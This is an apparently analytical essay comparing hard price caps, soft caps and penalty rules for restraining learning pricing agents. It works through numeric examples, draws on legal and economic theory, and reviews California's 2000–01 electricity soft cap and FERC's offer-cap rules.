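The fine produces the largest gap below the threshold because it is the same whether the price crosses by a cent or by a lot. The agent still pays it in about 4 percent of periods with the smaller noise and 14 percent with the larger. Under the weaker linear penalty, the agent aims above the threshold. Lowering its price there loses 3 in profit per unit, while the penalty takes 4 per unit only in periods when the price is over the threshold. Noise has little effect under the squared penalty because that penalty has no sharp edge.

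Noise in the threshold has the same effect as noise in the price if the agent cannot see the threshold before setting its price. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so price noise of 0.03 and threshold noise of 0.04 act like price noise of 0.05. A benchmark that the operator re-estimates every week could therefore push agents further below a fine's threshold than a fixed benchmark would, and it would also make any focal point less precise. An agent that sees each new threshold in time can move its price with it, which closes the gap again.

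## The rules compared under the same benchmark error

A benchmark error of 0.20 can move the price by 0.20, by less, or not at all, depending on the rule. The table applies six rules to the worked example, in which the competitive price is 1.50 and the agent's preferred price is 1.90. It assumes that the agent sees the threshold and finds its best price.

The last column adds a cost shock. The unit cost rises from an assumed 1.00, the value in the logit market, to 1.60. This raises the competitive price to 2.10 and the preferred price to 2.50, while the benchmark stays at 1.50.

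| Rule | Benchmark 1.30 | Benchmark 1.50 | Benchmark 1.70 | Cost shock, benchmark 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Competitive price* | *1.50* | *1.50* | *1.50* | *2.10* |
| Hard cap | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| Linear penalty, weight 2 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.30 |
| Linear penalty, weight 5 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Squared penalty, weight 15 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Hard cap with a band of 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
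| Fixed fine of 1.0 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.50 |

The hard cap passes the whole benchmark error on to the price. Adding a band of 0.10 raises every price by 0.10 and does not reduce the error.

Under the linear penalty with a weight of 2, the agent stops raising its price at 1.70. None of the three benchmarks is higher than that, so the benchmark changes only the size of the penalty, which is 0.80, 0.40 or zero.

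With a weight of 5, the agent stops at 1.40 if the benchmark is 1.30, because marginal profit there is exactly 5. At 1.50 and 1.70 marginal profit is lower than the weight, so the agent stays at the benchmark. As long as the benchmark is below the preferred price, a linear penalty gives

price = the higher of B and 1.90 − λ ÷ 10

The penalty weight therefore limits the damage from a benchmark that is too low, but a benchmark that is too high raises the price just as it would under a hard cap.

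The squared penalty moves the price three quarters of the way from 1.90 to the benchmark, so any benchmark error shifts the price by three quarters of that error, whether the benchmark is too high or too low.

With a fixed fine and a benchmark of 1.30, complying would cost the agent 1.80 in profit, so it pays the fine of 1.0 and charges 1.90. A benchmark that is 0.20 too low therefore leads to a higher price than one that is 0.20 too high.

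### When costs rise and the benchmark does not

After the cost shock, the hard cap forces the agent to lose 0.10 on every unit it sells. With the band, the price just covers the unit cost and leaves nothing for fixed costs. None of the four penalties forces sales below cost, but the linear penalty with a weight of 5 and the squared penalty both hold the price below the new competitive price of 2.10.

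A linear penalty with a weight above 9, or a squared penalty with a weight above 45, would force sales below cost. A fixed fine above 5 would bring the price down to 1.50.

### How the ranking changes

Suppose the three benchmarks are equally likely and costs do not change. The next table averages each rule's overcharges and shortfalls relative to the competitive price over the three cases. It also includes a linear penalty with a weight of 4.

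| Rule | Average overcharge | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Linear penalty, weight 2 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Linear penalty, weight 4 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Linear penalty, weight 5 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Squared penalty, weight 15 | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| Hard cap with a band of 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Fixed fine of 1.0 | 0.200 | 0 |

A weight of 4 does best because it equals marginal profit at the true competitive price, but a designer could choose exactly that weight only by luck. Among the six original rules, the ranking depends on how much harm a low price does. If a shortfall is as bad as an overcharge of the same size, the linear penalty with a weight of 5 ranks first, and the hard cap and the squared penalty tie for second. If a shortfall is between three and five times as bad, the squared penalty ranks first. Beyond five times, the weight of 2 and the fixed fine are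 best because they never push the price below 1.50. A designer who counted low prices as a gain for buyers would choose the hard cap.

A penalty's weight matters at least as much as its shape. A linear weight of 6 or a fine of more than 1.80 would reproduce the hard cap's prices at all three benchmarks. But the right weight depends on the size of the market. If the number of buyers doubled, a weight of 5 would give prices of 1.65, 1.65 and 1.70. The prices under the hard cap would not change, which is the cap's main advantage over penalties when nobody knows the profit curve.

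### Prices, sanctions and quantities

Legal theory has long distinguished between prices, which are like the linear penalty with a weight of 2, and sanctions, which are like the hard cap. The names come from Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). As Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) explain in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, a price lets people do as they like if they pay for the harm they cause, while a sanction punishes them for falling short of a required standard of behaviour. Sanctions require more information because the state has to know what the right behaviour is.

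In the comparison table, the weight of 2 works as a price, and errors in the benchmark do not affect the result. The weight of 5 works as a price when the benchmark is 1.30 and as a sanction when it is 1.50 or 1.70. But to bring the agent to 1.50 without relying on the benchmark, the designer still has to know that marginal profit at 1.50 is 4.

The economist Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which kind of control does better when a regulator is uncertain about a firm's costs. The regulator can charge for an activity or fix its amount. In Weitzman's model,

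advantage of charging = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the firm's marginal cost, c is the slope of marginal cost and b is the rate at which the marginal benefit to society falls. Charging is better when c is larger than b. If the marginal benefit falls steeply, getting the amount wrong does a lot of harm, so setting the amount directly is safer.

For a pricing agent, the hard cap corresponds to the fixed amount and the linear penalty to the charge. The slope c is 10, the amount by which marginal profit falls per unit of price, and b is the rate at which marginal harm grows as the price rises. In the cost shock, the competitive price rises by as much as the preferred price, as it would if b were zero, so the formula favours the penalty. A penalty weight of 4 would give a price of 2.10, equal to the new competitive price, even though the benchmark is 0.60 too low.

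Uncertainty about coordination reverses the result and favours a cap. Suppose closer coordination raises the sellers' preferred price from 1.90 to 2.10 while costs and the competitive price stay the same. The linear penalty with a weight of 4 now gives a price of 1.70, while a hard cap at 1.50 still gives 1.50. Weitzman's formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that a rise in the firm's marginal profit justifies expanding the activity. Uncertainty about costs still favours a penalty, and a designer usually faces both kinds of uncertainty.

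### When the agent cannot see the threshold

An operator may calculate the benchmark only after the agent has set its price. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed the same problem in law, where a court decides afterwards whether someone took reasonable care. In their model, x measures how far the person pushes a harmful activity, L(x) is the harm, and F(x) is the chance that the court's standard turns out to be below x. If violators pay for all the harm, a person's expected gain is

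benefit from x − F(x) × L(x)

Uncertainty about a legal standard encourages too much of an activity because people may escape liability. It also encourages too little, because cutting back lowers the chance of having to pay at all. Calfee and Craswell show that this second incentive disappears when violators pay only for the harm beyond the standard, since a slight violation then costs almost nothing. Uncertainty can then lead only to too much of the activity, so equal chances of error in either direction need not cancel out.

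The worked example gives the same results. Suppose the threshold will be 1.30, 1.50 or 1.70 with equal probability, and the agent must set its price before it knows which. A linear penalty resembles payment for the harm beyond the standard. With a weight of 5, the agent charges about 1.57, compared with 1.50 when it knows that the threshold is 1.50. A fixed fine applies in full as soon as the price exceeds the threshold, so uncertainty can lower the price instead. With a fine of 4, the agent charges 1.30, the lowest of the three thresholds, even though they average to the correct value of 1.50.

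Calfee and Craswell derive corrections for these distortions. One is to start the penalty with a jump of the right size:

jump = marginal harm × (1 − F) ÷ density of the threshold

F and the density are measured at the ideal level of the activity. If threshold errors are normally distributed around 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, F is 0.5 and the density is about 4. With a marginal harm of 4, the jump should be about 0.50. An agent penalized 0.50 for crossing the threshold, plus 4 per unit of excess, does best at 1.50.

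Their formula for a fixed fine works less well here. It divides marginal harm by the density, which gives a fine of about 1.00. With that fine, the agent does better at a price of 1.50 than at nearby prices, but better still by charging 1.90 and paying the fine. No fixed fine leads to a price of 1.50. If the fine is below about 1.46, the agent stays at 1.90 and pays it, and if the fine is higher, the agent drops its price to 1.43 or less.

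Another of their solutions is to pay people who do better than the standard. A court would have to examine everyone, including those who had caused no trouble, but a program can do this at almost no cost:

reward = π(p) − λ × (p − B)

The agent now earns a bonus for pricing below the benchmark. The benchmark only adds a constant to the reward, so it no longer affects the agent's choice. With a weight of 4, the agent charges 1.50 whatever the benchmark is, and 2.10 after the cost shock.

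The drawback is that this rule also lowers the prices of sellers that are already competing. If the agent's preferred price were 1.50, the same weight would push it down to 1.10. The ordinary linear penalty does not affect such a seller if the benchmark is correct. The benchmark is therefore most useful for determining when no penalty should apply.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci see a benefit in uncertainty. People with different costs of care all do exactly what a known standard requires, but when the standard is uncertain, those with higher costs take less care, as they should. By the same logic, a noisy penalty threshold would let a high-cost seller charge more than a low-cost one under a shared benchmark, whereas noise in a hard cap would only move every seller's limit.

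### When a cap beats a costly penalty

A separate branch of theory studies a monopolist that knows its own costs better than the regulator does. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, ask which prices a regulator should allow if it can neither tax nor subsidise the firm. They give conditions under which the regulator should simply cap the price. One set of conditions requires higher costs to be at least as likely as lower ones and restricts how consumer surplus and profit curve as output changes.

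Amador and Bagwell's optimal cap is the price at which the highest-cost firm the regulator wants to keep just breaks even. A cap based on the best estimate of the competitive price could be too low for that firm. Suppose unit cost is usually 1.00 but is 1.60 a tenth of the time, and a firm needs another 0.10 per unit for fixed costs. The cap must then be 1.70 to keep the product available at all times, which lets the seller overcharge by 0.20 the other nine tenths of the time. If sales stay constant, this is worthwhile only if each unit is worth at least 1.80 more to buyers than its price when costs are high. Amador and Bagwell similarly find that it can be best to let high-cost firms drop out.

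Taxes can improve on a cap. In *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2025), the regulator can tax the firm but not subsidise it. If fixed costs are low, higher costs are no more likely than lower ones, and certain other conditions hold, the best rule has no tax up to a benchmark price and a rising tax above it. This tax can become high enough to stop sales. In other markets, such as those where demand responds little to price and high costs are common, the best policy is not to intervene.

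Two example rules from Wei and Zou show the trade-off. One is a hard cap at 0.50, and the other taxes each unit at half the amount by which the firm's price exceeds 0.50. Demand is 1 − p, where p is the price buyers pay. The prices below follow from the firm's profit.

| Unit cost | Buyers pay with no rule | With the hard cap | With the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | no sales | 0.825 |

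The cap is much better for buyers when cost is 0.40, but it forces the firm out of the market when cost is 0.60. The tax keeps that firm in business, though its buyers pay slightly more than they would without any rule. Wei and Zou's optimal tax balances these effects. In their main numerical example, which weights profit and consumer surplus equally, a rising tax improves on leaving the firm unregulated, but no hard cap does.

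*Robust Monopoly Regulation* (Guo and Shmaya, 2025) reaches a conclusion more favourable to caps. The regulator in its model can use taxes and subsidies but knows almost nothing about costs or demand, not even which values are likely. It chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the gap between what it achieves and what it could have achieved with full information. If the regulator cares only about consumers, a price cap is enough. If it also values profit, the best rule adds a per-unit subsidy and limits the total subsidy.

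The difference comes largely from what the regulator knows. Wei and Zou's regulator knows how likely each cost is and can design the tax around those probabilities, while Guo and Shmaya's has to plan for the worst case. A designer with years of cost data is closer to Wei and Zou's regulator, and one launching a new product category is closer to Guo and Shmaya's.

### Where learning agents depart from the theory

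In all these models the firm knows its profit curve and responds to the rule immediately, but a learning agent has to discover both. After the cost shock, an agent under the linear penalty with a weight of 5 would at first keep charging 1.50 and lose money, just like a capped one. It would reach 2.00 only after enough exploration, while a capped agent could not charge that price however much it learned.

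In the models, an unprofitable firm can also close. A pricing agent often cannot, but under a penalty it can at least raise its price until nobody buys. If the rule charges the deduction per unit sold, the agent then incurs no deduction.

The biggest difference is that a deduction from an agent's reward doesn't have to involve money. In Wei and Zou's model, the tax raises the price that buyers pay, so the regulator has to use it sparingly. A deduction that exists only in the training program changes the agent's price without adding to what buyers pay, which removes one of the main arguments for preferring a cap. But the seller then loses real profit by leaving the penalty in place and has a reason to weaken it or switch it off, so someone outside the company would have to check the program.

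The theory of private costs also covers only a single monopolist, so it leaves out coordination between sellers. In their legal analysis, Calfee and Craswell assume that people care only about average gains and losses. This assumption fits agents better than people, however, because standard Q-learning also estimates averages.

### California's hard and soft caps

California's wholesale electricity market replaced a hard cap with a soft cap during its power crisis of 2000–01. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2006), which oversees US wholesale power prices, defines a soft cap as one that lets sellers bid above the limit if they can justify it, but doesn't let those bids set the market price. The sellers were companies run by people, and fuel costs and supplies changed at the same time, so the episode is evidence of how such caps fail, but it doesn't isolate their effects.

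The state's grid operator, the California ISO, introduced a hard cap of $250 in 1998 after the price of one kind of standby capacity jumped from under $10 per megawatt to $9,999.99. *Lessons from the California Electricity Crisis* (Wolak, 2003) reports that the average energy price from April 1998 to April 2000 was about $33 per MWh, within $2 of an estimated competitive price. Then a dry year reduced hydroelectric supplies. Average hourly imports in late summer fell from 6,764 MWh in 1999 to 3,627 MWh in 2000, and the remaining generators had far more power to raise prices.

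By early December 2000, the auction was not attracting enough power at $250. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC uncaps California power prices*, the operator had to find more than 250,000 MWh outside its auction in four days. Daily costs in the real-time market rose from an average of $4 million to $81 million. On December 8 the operator turned the $250 limit into a soft cap, and in January FERC's order lowered it to $150.

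Sellers that bid up to $150 received the market-clearing price, which could not exceed $150. If the operator needed power from a seller that bid more, it paid that seller its own bid. FERC required these higher-bidding sellers to file weekly reports and could order refunds, but generally only if it gave notice within 60 days.

The soft cap helped supply. The California ISO (2001) reported that more sellers took part in the real-time market, which relied less on outside purchases. But prices stayed very high. Wolak gives an average of $290 for January 2001, up from just under $180 in August 2000, even though peak demand was lower, at about 30,000 megawatts compared with nearly 44,000 in August. Thomas (2001), in *California's January energy bill more than $5 billion*, gives $278 for January with reserve services included, down from $326 in December.

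Part of the increase reflected real costs. Thomas reports that gas at the southern California border cost $10–12 per million British thermal units (BTU) through mid-January and more than $30 in February. A plant that burned 10 million BTU per MWh would have spent $100–120 per MWh on gas at the January prices and over $300 at the February price. A hard cap of $150 would have forced it to sell far below cost in February, but its fuel costs in early January do not explain a price of $290.

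The operator's estimates suggest that most high bids went well beyond costs. Oil & Gas Journal's *California ISO asks FERC for power cost investigation* reports $400 million in bids above the soft cap in December, of which the operator considered $240 million unjustified, and $350 million in January, of which it considered $315 million unjustified. These figures were preliminary and based on public data.

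According to Wolak, a generator with an affiliated gas company could justify high bids by helping to push up the published gas price in California and then using that price as evidence of its own costs. FERC reviewed the justifications only lightly, and Wolak concludes that the soft cap was effectively no cap. He was not a neutral observer, since he chaired the operator's market surveillance committee, which had warned FERC of this before the soft cap took effect.

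Calfee and Craswell's model explains why refunds were a weak deterrent even without false costs. A refund of the excess deters overcharging only if detection is certain. Suppose a seller bids $100 above its cost and has a 10 percent chance of having to return the excess. It expects to keep $90. The refund would have to be $1,000, ten times the excess, for the expected repayment to cancel the gain.

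The later fall in prices is not good evidence for caps either. In June 2001 FERC imposed a cap across the western states, again with exceptions for justified costs. FERC staff found that western utilities resold power on the spot market for about $35 per MWh between June and November 2001, far below the $92 cap, because supply was plentiful. Wolak attributes the crisis mainly to a shortage of long-term contracts, which meant generators gained from a high spot price on nearly everything they sold. By his account, the state had largely ended the crisis by signing such contracts before the June cap began.

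### A laboratory test of the soft cap

Laboratory markets can separate the effect of a temporary cost increase from everything else that happened in California. In *Experimental Evidence about the Persistence of High Prices in a Soft-Cap Auction*, Mount, Thomas and colleagues had groups of six people sell power in repeated auctions. The soft cap was $75, and a hard cap stopped all offers above $100. Each seller's most expensive units normally cost about $50. Early in the soft-cap sessions, the researchers temporarily raised that cost by $30.

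Among electricity professionals, the average price was $78.50 while costs were high and $75.95 after they returned to normal. In an earlier session with constant costs, the same professionals had sold most of their power below the soft cap. The cost increase gave them a reason to bid above the cap, and they kept doing so after costs fell. Among students, who had already practised in other auctions, the average price rose from $87.12 to $93.34 when costs fell.

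The experiment did not require sellers to justify their costs, so it tests only the practice of paying sellers their own high bids. It also did not compare this practice with a hard cap of $75. Still, it points to a risk for learning agents. A rule that lets prices rise during a real cost shock also lets agents learn how much they can earn from high prices, and some may keep their prices high after the shock ends.

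Letting the buyer refuse high prices made a large difference. When the buyer could cut its purchases by up to 100 megawatts as offers rose above $60, the students' average price after costs had fallen was $72.88 with the soft cap and $71.90 in an ordinary auction.

### Verified costs under a higher hard cap

US electricity markets later combined a soft cap with a higher hard cap. FERC's *Offer Caps in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (Order 831, 2016) limits each power plant's offer to the higher of $1,000 per MWh or its verified cost. When the operator calculates the market price, it counts verified costs only up to $2,000 per MWh. According to FERC (2017), a plant with higher verified costs can receive the amount above $2,000 as a separate payment, called uplift.

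A plant with a verified cost of $1,400, for example, can offer at $1,400 and may set the market price. If a plant's verified cost is $2,300, it counts as $2,000 in the price calculation, and the plant can recover the other $300 through uplift. FERC wanted market prices to reflect real costs above $1,000 and wanted plants with such costs to keep offering power.

The design checks costs before an offer can set the price, which corrects the main weakness of California's soft cap. California's sellers were paid their bids first and might have to give refunds later. PJM still uses the rule. Its *Energy Offer Verification* describes a check, in effect since April 2018, on every offer above $1,000. PJM caps offers that fail the initial check at $1,000, and the seller can then request an exception with supporting documents. The limits are so far above ordinary power prices that they protect against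 extreme offers but do little about moderate overcharging.

A pricing agent would need much tighter limits that still leave room for the competitive margin above verified cost. In the worked example, the designer could apply a linear penalty with a weight of 4 to prices above the benchmark of 1.50 and add a hard cap at 1.80. With correct data, the price is 1.50. If closer coordination raises the preferred price to 2.50 while costs stay the same, the penalty alone would allow a price of 2.10, but the cap limits it to 1.80.

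The cost shock also raises the preferred price to 2.50, but the competitive price is now 2.10. A fixed hard cap of 1.80 would still cover the unit cost of 1.60, though it would hold the price 0.30 below the competitive level. If the designer verified the cost increase of 0.60 and added it to both limits, the penalty would start at 2.10 and the hard cap would be 2.40, so the agent would charge 2.10.

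This works only if the verification is reliable. If a seller with unchanged costs falsely reported the same increase and passed verification, neither limit would affect it and it would charge its preferred price of 1.90. A hard cap fixed at 1.80 regardless of reported costs, like the $2,000 limit in Order 831, would hold its price to 1.80. But an honest seller whose verified cost rose to 1.95 would then lose 0.15 on every unit. An online marketplace could cover that loss by reducing the seller's commission, much as electricity operators cover such losses with uplift payments.
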